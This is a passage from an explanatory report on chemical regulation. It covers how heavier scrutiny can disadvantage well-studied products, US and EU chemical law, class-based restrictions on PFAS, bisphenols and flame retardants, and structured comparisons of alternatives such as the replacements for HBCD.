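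More studies also mean more false alarms. At the conventional significance threshold, a study of a harmless product has about a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Across 20 independent studies, the chance of at least one such result is 64%. If a single positive result is enough to trigger a restriction, a harmless product with 20 studies is about 13 times as likely to be restricted as one with a single study.

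A careful regulator would weigh all the studies together, but a product may come under pressure from elsewhere before that happens. Lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, surged after a 1979 study suggested a link to birth defects. The drug left the market in 1983, and scientists came to agree that it was at most a weak cause of birth defects.

### Old risks and new risks

Rules that exempt existing products can also favor the less-studied one. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argues that American law controls old risks by setting standards and new ones by screening:

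| | Standard setting, mostly for old products | Screening, mostly for new products |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the evidence | the agency | the company |
| What happens if evidence is missing | the product stays on sale | the product stays off the market |
| Effect of delay | the company puts off the cost of complying | the company puts off its income |
| Cost to industry | the law usually limits it | the law rarely mentions it |

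Stricter rules for the product regulators know less about can still create a scrutiny penalty, because screening requires data on new products that established ones never had to supply. The new product can end up both better documented and more expensive. Huber later argued in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* that the risks with the best scientific information therefore tend to be the less serious ones.

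The cost of screening can keep even a harmless product off the market. If licensing tests cost $20 million and a pesticide would earn its maker $19 million, nobody will submit it. Huber adds that this favors pesticides that kill many kinds of insect over more selective ones, because a larger market makes the cost easier to recover. The first company to test a product also pays for results that its competitors can use for free once they are published.

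Huber gives examples of the harm this can do. FDA took ten years to approve the sweetener aspartame, and could not lawfully approve it just for being safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept legal by a special act. FDA also banned plastic bottles made of acrylonitrile because traces of the carcinogenic plastic leached into drinks. It had no power to compare that risk with that of glass soda bottles, which had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year by exploding.

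These cases show that screening can protect a worse product, but Huber goes further, claiming that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. The essay offers little data for that claim, and solvents such as 1-bromopropane are counterexamples. If new products are often worse, it makes sense to screen them more strictly. Huber's argument is strongest where good evidence shows that the established product is more harmful, as with cigarettes.

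### How TSCA treats existing and new chemicals

When Congress passed TSCA in 1976, it let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market without new tests. Wagner reports that a 1984 review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found no toxicity information for 76–82% of largely unregulated industrial chemicals. The figures were 38% for pesticides and 25% for drugs, whose makers generally have to submit tests for both kinds of product. Companies had tested chemicals made in large amounts no more often than those made in small amounts, even though the potential exposure was greater.

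EPA could order a company to test an existing chemical only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure to it might be substantial. So the agency needed some evidence before it could require more. By 1989 it had received complete test data for only six chemicals.

TSCA requires a company to notify EPA before producing a new chemical and to hand over any test results it has, but sets no minimum list of tests. A 1983 congressional study found that only about 17% of these notices contained any information on long-term effects. Without tests, EPA usually judged a chemical by its structural similarity to known toxins. About 10% of notices led to some form of restriction. This screening was therefore much lighter than the drug and pesticide reviews that prompted many of Huber's complaints.

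The review of new chemicals can still influence which substitute a company chooses. GAO notes that companies may use existing chemicals instead of new ones, partly because of the review, and that these may raise the same concerns as the chemical they replace. GAO does not estimate how often this happens.

The 2016 reform made the law stricter for both new and existing chemicals. EPA must now make a safety finding on each new chemical before production starts and evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority. It can also order tests more easily. Dosunmu and colleagues report that since 2021 the agency has reviewed new PFAS and other persistent chemicals more thoroughly. But more than 42,000 chemicals were in use in the United States as of May 2024, so most existing ones will wait a long time for an evaluation.

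Recent court rulings could slow that work. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) describes how a federal appeals court on September 15 threw out EPA's 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride and the agency's finding that it poses an unreasonable risk. The court held that EPA must support its decisions under TSCA with substantial evidence, a stricter standard than in general administrative law. In this case a well-studied product escaped restriction, but if other courts take the same view, EPA will be able to restrict only chemicals with very strong evidence against them, which would protect little-studied substitutes even more.

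Congress has been considering changes to the review of new chemicals. Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026) describes a Republican draft that would speed up approvals, limit the concerns EPA could raise, and prioritize chemicals with evidence of health or safety benefits. Senate Republicans released their own draft in February. According to IHMM (2026), the Senate committee behind it calls the current process "both uncertain and costly" and says it discourages innovation, much as Huber argued. *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill* (Borst, 2026) reports that environmental groups called the draft "worse than we could have imagined". Faster approval would reduce the advantage of older chemicals, but if EPA approved new ones with less evidence, companies would have more untested substitutes.

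Neither draft is likely to become law this year. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January after winning the November elections. Aidala wrote after the elections, in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026), that the outgoing Congress might renew the fees companies pay under TSCA but would probably not make more substantive changes. Those fees cover roughly a quarter of the cost of EPA's new chemicals program, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026).

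### REACH and "no data, no market"

European law treats old and new chemicals more equally. Under REACH's "no data, no market" rule, companies must register both, and the required tests increase with tonnage. A company therefore can't avoid registration by switching to an older chemical, although it may face fewer tests if it chooses one made in small amounts.

REACH is less effective at ensuring data quality, because registration comes before any detailed evaluation. ECHA later checks some of the files for compliance, and has found missing or inadequate safety data. Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues noted in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication* (2011) that gaps remained and that little had been done about them. More than a decade later, Slunge and colleagues found that basic data were still often missing. A company with an incomplete file can keep selling its product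 in the meantime, while one that reports a serious hazard gives authorities evidence they could use to restrict its product.

### Why companies may choose not to test

Wagner argues that American liability law also rewards ignorance. People who sue over an illness must show scientific evidence that the product can cause it. If the manufacturer has never tested the product, that evidence often doesn't exist, because few victims can afford the research. If the manufacturer has tested it and found a problem, the results can be used in court. Several laws require companies to report evidence of harm, but a company that never looks for harm has no such evidence to report. An AI developer that publishes its safety tests could face a similar disadvantage.

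To test the argument, Wagner collected data on 43 chemicals covered by a federal disclosure law. The number of published court cases about a chemical correlated strongly with the number of epidemiological studies on it (0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). The number of patents mentioning a chemical had almost no correlation (0.09) with the number of long-term animal studies. Companies were finding new uses for these chemicals without a matching increase in safety research.

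The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. A chemical that harms people will attract both studies and lawsuits, and lawsuits can also prompt research, as happened with Bendectin. Wagner found no correlation between court cases and long-term laboratory studies, even though such studies can also reveal harm. The data omit settlements and cases without a published opinion. The correlation fits the theory that studies lead to lawsuits, but it can't show that companies avoid testing for that reason.

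Wagner's later work describes more active ways of controlling the evidence. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies also pay to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, adds that many companies have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that courts rely on. These tactics work against the scrutiny penalty, since a company that casts doubt on the evidence may keep a well-studied product on the market.

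### Why researchers return to the same chemicals

Academic research could fill the gaps that companies leave, but much of it concerns chemicals that are already well known. Grandjean and colleagues counted how often individual chemicals appeared in 119,636 articles published in 78 environmental journals between 2000 and 2009. Copper appeared in 9,573 articles and lead in 8,926. The 20 most-studied chemicals hardly changed in rank over the decade.

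The researchers then looked up 13 chemicals that EPA had made priorities in 2006 because little was known about them. All 13 together had 352 mentions in ten years, while copper alone had 27 times as many. A single chemical accounted for 242 of the 352. EPA's list made little difference, since the group averaged 36 mentions a year before it appeared and 39 afterwards. One exception was the antimicrobial triclocarban, which went from 8 mentions in 2000–06 to 35 in 2007–10.

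Grandjean and colleagues call this a *Matthew effect*, after the Bible verse in which those who have much receive more. Laboratories already own instruments that measure metals cheaply, and supervisors steer students toward subjects they know. Funding agencies can find expert reviewers more easily for a familiar topic, and its results are easier to predict.

Some of this attention is justified, because people are still exposed to lead and other metals. The count also gives a passing measurement the same weight as a major review. But it suggests that one product can stay better documented than another for decades without any company trying to make that happen. Regulators who rely on academic researchers to study a substitute may therefore wait a long time.

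### When testing pays

Companies can also gain from testing. Drug and pesticide makers can't sell their products without it, and good results may reassure customers. Some American courts don't hold a company liable for harms that the best research of the time could not have revealed. Testing can catch a problem before it becomes a disaster on the scale of asbestos, which had led to an estimated 33,000 to 50,000 lawsuits by 1987.

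Wagner doubts that these benefits are enough for most chemicals. Buyers tend to assume products are safe whether or not anyone has tested them, and they rarely connect an illness with something they used decades earlier. The legal protection varies by state, and a company can lose it if a court decides its research fell slightly short.

Monsanto's case shows how hard it is to judge voluntary testing from the outside. In 1981 its chief executive said the company took the lead in testing and that regulators were irrelevant to its efforts. But in 1993 it objected to an EPA requirement for basic screening tests costing $200,000 to $328,000 per chemical. Wagner suggests that Monsanto's safety program may have relied on published research, in which case the company might have been replacing chemicals known to be harmful with unstudied ones.

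Drugs and pesticides had far more data than other chemicals in the National Research Council's figures, which suggests that market access is a strong incentive for testing. Market access is worth less if untested rivals can be sold anyway. For example, FDA authorized some e-cigarettes, but unauthorized disposables still took a large share of the market.

### Reducing the penalty

Regulators could correct for missing data by assuming that an untested chemical is about as hazardous as its closest tested relatives until its maker shows otherwise. In the example with scores of 3 and 2.6, this would remove nearly all of the less-studied relative's unearned advantage. But applying this assumption only to new products would strengthen the bias toward old ones that Huber describes.

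Regulators can also add a safety factor for missing studies, like the extra factor of 10 in EPA's reference dose for GenX. This rewards testing, because good results could raise the limit as much as tenfold. But the factor can overcorrect, and at first it made GenX look more toxic than PFOA. It also does nothing about chemicals that no regulator has assessed, which have the largest data gaps.

Requiring the same data for rival products would address the problem more directly. Huber proposed that a single agency should regulate all products that do the same job, old or new, by roughly the same criteria. The main obstacle is cost. In the mid-1990s a cancer test cost $2 million to $4 million per chemical, so testing all 42,000 chemicals now in use would cost $84 billion to $168 billion even at those prices. Regulators could reduce the cost by requiring cheap screening tests for every product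 with significant exposure and reserving expensive studies for those that raise concern.

Courts could also give companies a reason to test. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) proposes that courts treat a failure to test as a public nuisance, a legal wrong against the community. Nobody would have to prove an injury first, so a company could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant. Judges would have to decide how much testing is enough, and a company that met that standard would still need some protection from lawsuits based on its own results.

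## Regulating chemicals by class

Testing every chemical in use would cost tens of billions of dollars, and banning chemicals one at a time leaves similar, untested ones on sale. *Class-based regulation* restricts a group of related chemicals together. A manufacturer who gives up one can't switch to another in the group, and the regulator can act without a full set of tests on each. How well this works depends on which chemicals the regulator includes in the group.

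### Four ways to draw a class

| Basis | Example | What it catches | What it misses or wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Washington State's rule on bisphenols in drink cans | untested relatives, including new ones | misses slightly different molecules with the same effect; includes harmless relatives |
| Mechanism of harm | France's neonicotinoid ban, later extended to two insecticides that act on the same nerve receptors | chemicals that makers assign to another family | misses chemicals that do harm in another way or whose mechanism nobody has studied |
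| Shared property | treating PFAS as a group because they persist | chemicals of unknown toxicity | misses toxic chemicals that break down; includes persistent ones that may do no other harm |
| Use | California's 2018 law on flame retardants in furniture | every chemical that does the job | misses the same chemicals in other products |

Classes based on chemical structure are the easiest to enforce, because a chemist can tell from the formula whether a substance belongs. Placing a chemical in a class based on mechanism requires test results, so a newly invented chemical usually isn't covered at first.

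Dosunmu and colleagues note that some researchers want to manage PFAS on the basis of persistence alone, without requiring proof of toxicity. They argue that persistent chemicals accumulate. If a factory releases one tonne a year of a chemical with a half-life of one year, the amount in the environment levels off at about 1.4 tonnes. If the chemical never breaks down, 50 tonnes will have built up after 50 years, and stopping production then removes none of it. Any harm discovered late will therefore be hard to reverse.

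### Read-across

Regulators seldom have tests on every member of a class, so they infer the properties of an untested chemical from those of tested ones, a method called *read-across*. An assessor chooses tested chemicals that resemble the untested one, then has to explain why the resemblance matters for the harm in question, for example because the body turns both chemicals into the same toxic compound. If a property changes steadily across the group, say with the length of a carbon chain, the assessor can estimate a missing value from the trend. EPA used a simple form of read-across when it rated Firemaster 550's brominated ingredients from tests on a related compound.

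To validate the method, researchers hide the known result for one tested chemical, predict it from the others, and compare the two. Repeating this for every tested chemical in the class gives an error rate. Suppose the method correctly identifies 80% of harmful chemicals and 80% of harmless ones, and a regulator applies it to 100 untested chemicals, of which 20 are harmful. It will flag 16 harmful chemicals and 16 harmless ones, so half of the flagged chemicals will be harmless. It will also clear four harmful chemicals. The error rate for untested chemicals could be higher than the validation suggests, because researchers tend to test chemicals they already suspect, and the untested ones may differ.

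Read-across can also work for one property and fail for another. A prediction based on BPA would be roughly right about how estrogenic BPS is in cell tests but, judging by the pig studies, would underestimate blood exposure by a factor of 150 to 250. Among PFAS, predicting from chain length would wrongly suggest that PFHxS leaves the body faster than PFOS. In both cases, the prediction would have made the substitute look safer than it was.

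### Flame retardants: one class or fourteen?

Organohalogen flame retardants are carbon-based compounds that contain bromine, chlorine or another halogen. Health and consumer groups petitioned the CPSC, the US product safety regulator, to ban them as a class from furniture, children's products, mattresses and electronics casings. The commission voted in 2017 to take up the petition. It also asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to assess the hazards of the whole class.

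The National Academies' *A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants* (2019) concluded that these chemicals were too varied to assess as a single class. The committee divided them into 14 subclasses by structure, physical and chemical properties, and predicted biological activity, and recommended using these subclasses as at least a starting point. The National Academies expected this approach to be cheaper and more efficient than assessing each chemical separately.

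Both sides of the debate over classes now cite the report. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, told Mongabay that the report supports the case against broad classes. The report states that "forming and evaluating broad subclasses is still a class approach" and calls hundreds of individual assessments unrealistic. The council is right that the committee rejected a single hazard conclusion for all these chemicals, but it did not recommend returning to reviewing them one at a time.

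Banning PentaBDE's whole subclass of flame retardants would still have allowed both of its main replacements, chlorinated Tris and Firemaster 550. *Hazard assessment of organohalogen flame retardants*, from pinfa, a trade association for halogen-free flame retardants, lists several of the 14 subclasses. PentaBDE belongs with the diphenyl ethers, chlorinated Tris with the organophosphates, and the brominated ingredients of Firemaster 550 with the phthalates and benzoates. Banning all organohalogens would have stopped both replacements, but it would still have allowed triphenyl phosphate, a halogen-free ingredient of Firemaster 550.

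Hazard predictions work best for narrow classes of similar chemicals, but preventing regrettable substitution requires classes wide enough to include whatever users would switch to. The committee was asked only about hazard assessment, so its 14 subclasses are not necessarily the right units for a ban.

In nonbinding guidance issued in 2017, CPSC urged manufacturers to avoid organohalogen flame retardants in the four kinds of product. Its staff have since worked on assessing the chemicals by subclass, but no federal ban has followed. California's 2018 furniture law covers flame retardants regardless of their structure, so it doesn't depend on defining subclasses.

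### Bisphenols in food packaging

In December 2024 the European Commission adopted *Regulation (EU) 2024/3190*, which bans BPA and "other hazardous bisphenols" in plastics, coatings, inks and most other synthetic materials that touch food. It defines a bisphenol by its structure, as two hydroxyphenyl groups (rings that each carry a hydroxyl group) joined by one bridging atom. But apart from BPA, the ban covers only bisphenols that the EU has classified in the top hazard categories for cancer, mutations, reproductive harm or hormone disruption.

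The ban covers BPS because regulators have classified it as toxic to reproduction. A bisphenol that nobody has tested well enough to classify can stay on the market, so within the class, better-studied chemicals are still more likely to be banned than less-studied ones. The class approach mainly makes regulation faster, because once the EU classifies another bisphenol, the ban extends to it without a new food-packaging law. Manufacturers already using that bisphenol can continue at least until the Commission decides, if they apply for authorization within nine months.

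A 2019 Washington State law lets regulators restrict groups of chemicals when safer alternatives are available, according to Samuels in *BPA-free Does Not Mean Bisphenol-free*. In May 2023 the state banned drink-can linings based on any chemical with two phenol rings connected by a single linking atom. The rule does not require each chemical to have a hazard classification, and it covers untested bisphenols, but only in drink-can linings.

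Samuels also points to a gap in the definitions. Manufacturers use BPA to make BADGE (bisphenol A diglycidyl ether), a building block of epoxy resins. BADGE has BPA's two rings and bridge, but a reactive epoxy group is attached to each of BPA's hydroxyl groups, so it is not strictly a bisphenol. Samuels reports that it has similar health effects, and it remains common in epoxy glues, paints and coatings.

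Samuels wrote before the EU adopted its final text, which partly addresses the problem. The regulation defines "bisphenol derivatives" separately but, as with bisphenols, bans them only if the EU has classified them as hazardous. If BADGE escapes that provision, it is because it lacks such a classification, not because of its structure. The ban on articles manufactured using BPA may also cover some BADGE-based food coatings, since BADGE is made from BPA. Neither provision applies to glues and paints that don't touch food.

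The Independent reported that the regulation took effect on January 20, 2025, with transition periods of 18 to 36 months depending on the product. The ban generally applies from July 20, 2026, according to *Ban on bisphenol A and other bisphenols in materials and articles*, from the French public institute Ineris. The longest transition periods run until January 2028.

### The proposal to restrict all PFAS

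In January 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that the EU restrict PFAS as a group. According to the compliance service ChemLinked, the proposal covers more than 10,000 substances, which it defines by their carbon-fluorine structure. It applies to all uses except firefighting foams, which the EU restricted separately in October 2025.

ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment finished its opinion on the proposal in March 2026. It confirmed the hazards of PFAS, including their persistence and mobility, and concluded that existing rules do not control emissions well enough. The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis, which weighs costs and alternatives, published a draft opinion the same month supporting a ban with exemptions for specific uses. The draft received 3,511 comments from 44 countries, according to *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la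 Flor Tejero, 2026).

The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on November 19, according to *Universal PFAS Restriction*, by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific. The restriction does not yet bind anyone because the Commission still has to draft the law. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to do so in early 2027.

The committees evaluated PFAS manufacturing and 14 sectors in detail, including textiles, cosmetics and electronics. They did not do this for eight other sectors raised during consultation, including military equipment, machinery and seals. The draft opinion recommended temporarily exempting every use in these eight sectors until it is evaluated. This is understandable, since a sudden ban could remove a part that has no substitute. But the least-studied uses then get the most lenient treatment, and companies in those sectors have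 little reason to hurry the evaluation.

Exemptions also have to be enforced. The risk committee wanted exempted users to monitor their PFAS, report on them and plan how to manage them. De la Flor Tejero notes that the socio-economic committee supported such conditions in its draft, but could not say whether they were proportionate and doubted that all of them could be enforced. Its doubts about enforcement seem reasonable, because a third of EU countries carried out no targeted checks on existing PFAS restrictions between 2020 and 2025, according to the European Court of Auditors.

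### Essential uses

The *essential use* principle is a simpler way to decide on exemptions. A use qualifies if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no acceptable alternative exists. In 2020 the Commission promised to phase out all PFAS uses that are not essential. Dosunmu and colleagues cite medical devices as a use that may be essential and cosmetics as one that is not.

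An essential-use test would let regulators end a trivial use without calculating how much harm it does. The socio-economic committee instead asks whether a ban's costs are proportionate to its benefits, so it could exempt a trivial use that is expensive to end and refuse to exempt a valuable one that has a cheap substitute. But the essential-use test also requires judgment, because a waterproof jacket may be a luxury for a commuter and a necessity for a mountain rescuer.

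Environmental groups want few exemptions, all with strict time limits, according to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026). A time limit gives users a reason to look for a replacement. However, uses exempted as essential still pollute. If they caused 40% of emissions, even a perfectly enforced ban on all other uses would cut emissions by no more than 60%.

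### Can one-at-a-time review keep up?

Supporters of regulating by class argue that regulators who review one chemical at a time can never catch up. In *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), the European Court of Auditors found that restricting a single PFAS takes five years on average and often leads manufacturers to switch to another. More than 1,400 PFAS are in production and use. Restricting them 50 at a time would take the EU 140 years, even if manufacturers introduced no new ones.

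The universal proposal has already taken longer than the average restriction of a single PFAS. Its formal evaluation alone lasted almost five and a half years. That is still very fast for 10,000 chemicals, but the work has delayed other action, even on well-documented PFAS. The auditors found that the EU had not started any other new PFAS restriction since the proposal.

Other class-based restrictions in Europe have stalled. In 2022 the Commission published a roadmap for restricting groups of chemicals, including flame retardants, bisphenols and PFAS. Nearly two-thirds of the roadmap's 22 files were effectively frozen, according to a review by two environmental organizations reported in EEB's *Europe’s bold chemical safety drive is on ice*. Restricting a whole class affects more industries at once, so more companies have a reason to oppose the rule.

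### When members of a class differ

The industry mainly objects that chemicals in a broad class do not share the same hazards or exposures. The American Chemistry Council told Mongabay that Vermont's environment department spent more than a year reviewing the research and found it was "not feasible to regulate PFAS as a Class" at that time. Manufacturers also want regulators to exclude chemicals that appear safer from a class.

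Chemicals in the same class can differ greatly. In the cell tests described earlier, the most estrogenic bisphenol was about 100 times as potent as BPS. Honeybees tolerate thousands of times more acetamiprid than imidacloprid, although both are neonicotinoids. Detergents are an even better example for the industry's argument, because a ban on all alkylbenzene sulfonates would have blocked the successful 1964 switch from the branched form to the linear one.

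Fluoropolymers, the PFAS plastics in nonstick coatings, are a harder case. Their makers argue that the molecules are too large to enter cells, so a finished coating poses little danger. But factories making fluoropolymers released PFOA and later GenX. A regulator who looked only at the finished plastic would miss this pollution. Strict emission controls could address it without a ban, if regulators enforced them better than they did at Fayetteville Works.

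These examples support restricting every chemical in a class by default, unless a company proves with good data that its product is an exception. This would reverse the scrutiny penalty, because testing could get a product onto the market instead of producing evidence against it. The EU bisphenol rule, by contrast, permits a bisphenol until the evidence is strong enough to classify it as hazardous.

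### Moving outside the class

A class ban can also push users toward something even less familiar. In the earlier worked example, where products that could do the job have an average hazard of 2, switching to a close relative cuts expected harm by 25%, with a 6% chance that harm rises. If a class ban forces users onto an unrelated product instead, expected harm falls by 47%, and the chance that it rises is about 4%.

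The unrelated substitute is less harmful on average, but its hazard is harder to predict. It has about a 0.6% chance of being at least one and a half times as harmful as the original, compared with 0.2% for the related substitute. This difference matters if the worst outcomes are irreversible. The calculation also omits the benefits people lose if no unrelated substitute works as well.

Companies switch to a different class of chemicals when they can. For example, organophosphate flame retardants replaced PBDEs in many products. To track such switches, the EU bisphenol rule requires companies that still use exempted bisphenols to report on alternatives.

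### Has a class rule reduced total harm?

There is no good evidence yet that any of these class rules has reduced total harm. The PFAS restriction is not in force, and the EU bisphenol ban is too recent to assess.

The fall in flame retardants after Californians replaced their furniture followed a new fire standard, which removed the need for these chemicals but didn't ban them as a group. It therefore isn't evidence for the class approach, although Mongabay presents it as early evidence. The decline in fluorine in pilot whales isn't evidence for class rules either, because it followed phase-outs of individual PFAS.

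France's 2018 ban on all neonicotinoids comes closest to a direct test of regulating by class, because researchers counted birds before and after it and found that their numbers recovered slightly. But the EU banned outdoor use of the three most important neonicotinoids in the same year, so the bird counts can't show whether banning the rest of the class helped. They also don't measure harm to fish from whatever farmers used instead.

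The EU bisphenol ban could provide better evidence, because laboratories already measure BPA, BPS and BPF in urine. Surveys taken after the last transition period ends in 2028 could show whether exposure to the banned bisphenols has fallen, but they would also have to test for unclassified bisphenols and any new materials used to line cans.

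## Comparing alternatives before restricting a product

A class ban removes the closest substitutes, but manufacturers still need a replacement and may choose a bad one. An *alternatives assessment* is a structured comparison of the possible replacements for a product, made before anyone restricts or replaces it. It ranks the options against each other, whereas a risk assessment estimates the danger from a given level of exposure. Assessors can therefore identify the better of two chemicals without determining whether either is safe.

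The National Research Council's *A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (2014) draws on ten earlier methods. These are its main steps:

1. Define the function. Assessors establish what the chemical does in the product and how well a replacement has to do it. If the chemical does nothing necessary, the maker can drop it without a formal comparison.
2. List the options, including other materials and changes in design. The list depends on how assessors describe the problem. If the chemical of concern is PentaBDE, its relative decaBDE counts as an alternative, but if the concern is all PBDEs, it does not.
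3. Screen for hazards. Assessors start with properties such as solubility, which are cheap to measure and help predict where a chemical will go. They then compare the evidence on cancer, reproductive harm, toxicity to wildlife and other effects.
4. Compare exposure. Many earlier methods assumed that people would encounter the replacement in the same amounts as the original. The National Research Council accepts a comparison of hazards alone only when assessors expect similar exposure.
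5. Look for harm elsewhere in the life cycle, such as in the factories that make the replacement or the landfills that receive it.
6. Check performance and cost. This step is optional, because a regulator may not have the information.

If no option is acceptable, the Council recommends research into new ones, guided by the reasons each candidate failed.

To count as safer, an option should be no worse than the original on the problem that prompted the search, and should do less harm overall. The Council lets assessors decide how to weigh different harms, but wants them to write down their rules at the start. That makes it harder to pick a rule afterwards to suit a favored product. Under this approach, the EU would have had to state how much extra harm to fish it would accept to protect bees before it restricted neonicotinoids.

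### Scoring a chemical with missing data

Assessors often summarize hazards with a scoring tool. GreenScreen, from the nonprofit Clean Production Action, scores each chemical from Benchmark-1 (avoid) to Benchmark-4 (prefer). Under *GreenScreen v1.5a* (2026), assessors rate 20 kinds of hazard. They record a data gap only if test results, data on related chemicals and computer models together cannot support a rating.

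Clean Production Action's *GreenScreen Benchmark data requirements* (2018) limits how many data gaps a chemical can have at each score. One clear finding, such as that a chemical causes cancer, is enough for Benchmark-1. Benchmark-3 requires data on four of the five most serious health hazards (cancer, genetic damage, reproductive harm and developmental harm) and allows a gap only for the fifth, hormone activity. Benchmark-4 allows no gaps. A chemical with too many gaps drops to a lower score marked "DG", or to "U" for unspecified.

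This table applies those rules to three invented chemicals. Higher scores are better.

| Chemical | Ratings where data exist | Data gaps | Score if gaps are neutral | GreenScreen score | Score if every gap hides a high hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | moderate for cancer, otherwise low | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | all low | reproductive harm, hormone activity | 4 | 2 (DG) | 1 |
| C | all low | cancer, reproductive harm, developmental harm | 4 | U | 1 |

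If assessors treat missing data as neutral, chemical A, the better-studied option, ranks last. If they count missing data fully against a chemical, A ranks first without any new testing. The neutral approach penalizes chemicals for having been studied, while the worst-case approach would reject many harmless chemicals. The 2026 version of GreenScreen requires assessors to report the worst case along with the score, unless expert judgment rules out the hazard.

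How buyers use the scores affects whether chemical C's maker has a reason to test it. A company that avoids only Benchmark-1 chemicals would still buy C, and the maker would have a reason not to test it, since one bad result could lower its score to 1. If buyers insist on Benchmark-3 or better, the maker has a reason to fill the gaps in its safety data.

### HBCD in building insulation

HBCD (hexabromocyclododecane) is a brominated flame retardant that manufacturers used mainly in polystyrene insulation boards. It persists in the environment, builds up in living things and is very toxic to aquatic life. In April 2011 the EPA brought together companies, academics and environmental groups to compare replacements.

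EPA's *Flame Retardant Alternatives for Hexabromocyclododecane (HBCD)* (2014) defined HBCD's function narrowly. A replacement had to let polystyrene foam meet fire codes without spoiling the foam, and it had to work in existing manufacturing. The report found only three chemicals that qualified, all brominated. One was a new polymer, a very large molecule made of butadiene and styrene units with bromine attached. The other two were derivatives of TBBPA, another brominated flame retardant.

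| Hazard | HBCD | Polymer | TBBPA derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | moderate | low | moderate |
| Reproductive harm | moderate | low | moderate |
| Developmental harm | high | low | moderate |
| Aquatic toxicity | very high | low | low |
| Persistence | high | very high | high to very high |
| Buildup in living things | very high | low | high |

Many of these ratings are predictions. EPA reasoned that such large molecules would rarely escape from the foam or enter the body, and it expected the polymer to be safer than HBCD. But it wrote that the polymer's "long-term behavior in the environment is not currently known". The ratings apply only to versions without small molecules, and a 2013 rule requires companies to notify EPA before making other versions.

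In *HBCD alternatives assessment* (2013), a response to the draft, Blum's Green Science Policy Institute objected that EPA had rated the polymer but not the substances it might break down into, and had left out the workers who make it from butadiene, a known carcinogen. The institute added that scientists had once considered decaBDE inert for similar reasons, before they learned that living things can absorb it and turn it into more toxic compounds. It called the polymer a textbook regrettable substitution, but it defined the term to include any replacement with different risks.

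### What the polymer breaks down into

American makers of polystyrene insulation switched to a polymer flame retardant. In January 2019, Christoph Koch, Bernd Sures and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen reported that ultraviolet light and heat could break it down. Technology Networks' *Environmentally friendly flame retardants could degrade into harmful compounds* reports 75 breakdown products after three hours of ultraviolet light, eight of which contained bromine. After 36 weeks of heat, there were seven breakdown products, one of which contained bromine. The ultraviolet dose was equivalent to at most nine days of natural sunlight, according to Eos.

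The manufacturer replied that Koch should have tested the polymer inside foam. Green Building Advisor's *Researcher tempers warning on insulation flame retardant* also reports that Koch did not run the same tests on treated insulation, although Eos reported that the samples were foam. The manufacturer also complained that Koch had not disclosed a part-time job at Rockwool, which sells competing mineral wool insulation. The researchers said that the study used only university funds.

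The objection about foam matters because ultraviolet light hardly penetrates the material. Beach, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Assessment of a Polymeric Brominated Flame Retardant in Polystyrene Foams*, used high-temperature tests to predict how fast the polymer degrades at ordinary temperatures. They estimated that 1% would break down in 100 years at 50 °C and in 1,000 years at 20 °C. At the slower rate, 1,000 tonnes of the polymer in cool walls would lose about 10 kilograms a year.

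The polymer's stability after disposal is less certain. *Abiotic degradation of the brominated polymeric flame retardant “Polymeric FR”*, a thesis from Duisburg-Essen, concludes that significant breakdown is most likely in landfills, where foam may be exposed to both water and prolonged heat. Beach and colleagues' estimates cover heat and oxygen, so they may not apply to landfills. According to a journal commentary summarized by Construction Links, the polymer could also escape during manufacturing and installation.

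The breakdown products have so far looked fairly mild. In *Photolytic degradation of novel polymeric and monomeric brominated flame retardants*, Smollich, Büter and colleagues (2022) found that mixtures produced by ultraviolet light did not affect estrogen or androgen receptors. Aquatic worms reacted temporarily, but their growth and reproduction were not harmed over 28 days. In another experiment, reported in *Investigating the photolytic degradation of novel monomeric and polymeric brominated flame retardants*, the mixtures immobilized water fleas at high concentrations but did not affect algae. Koch and Sures themselves wrote later in 2019 that the risk "seems to be rather limited" while manufacturers use the polymer only in building insulation.

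A 2025 study found worse results for two other polymers, both made from TBBPA and used in electronics. Green Science Policy Institute's *Scientists Discover Potential for Serious Harm From Chemical Loophole* (2025) reports that the polymers broke down into dozens of smaller molecules, which harmed zebrafish in toxicity tests. Levels in the environment were highest near electronic waste recycling sites. These findings undermine the assumption that large molecules are safe, but they are weak evidence about the insulation polymer, which has different building blocks.

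On present evidence, replacing HBCD with the polymer was an improvement and does not meet the harm condition for regrettable substitution. EPA's assessment was better than its 2005 ratings of Firemaster 550, partly because it prominently identified a question that nobody could yet answer. That question is still only partly answered, and the polymer's persistence makes it more important.

### Where the law requires a comparison

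California's Safer Consumer Products program began in 2013. The state names a product and a chemical in it, and manufacturers must compare alternatives or remove the chemical. The comparison must include costs, and firms that choose an alternative must plan the switch and confirm that they made it. The state then decides whether to restrict the product.

The program has been slow, listing fewer than ten combinations of product and chemical in its first ten years. Its first listing, in 2017, covered children's foam sleeping mats containing chlorinated Tris or a related flame retardant. A year later the legislature banned nearly all flame retardants from many children's products, without waiting for a comparison of each one. The program listed tires containing the additive 6PPD in 2023, almost three years after scientists linked one of the additive's breakdown products to mass deaths of coho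 salmon.

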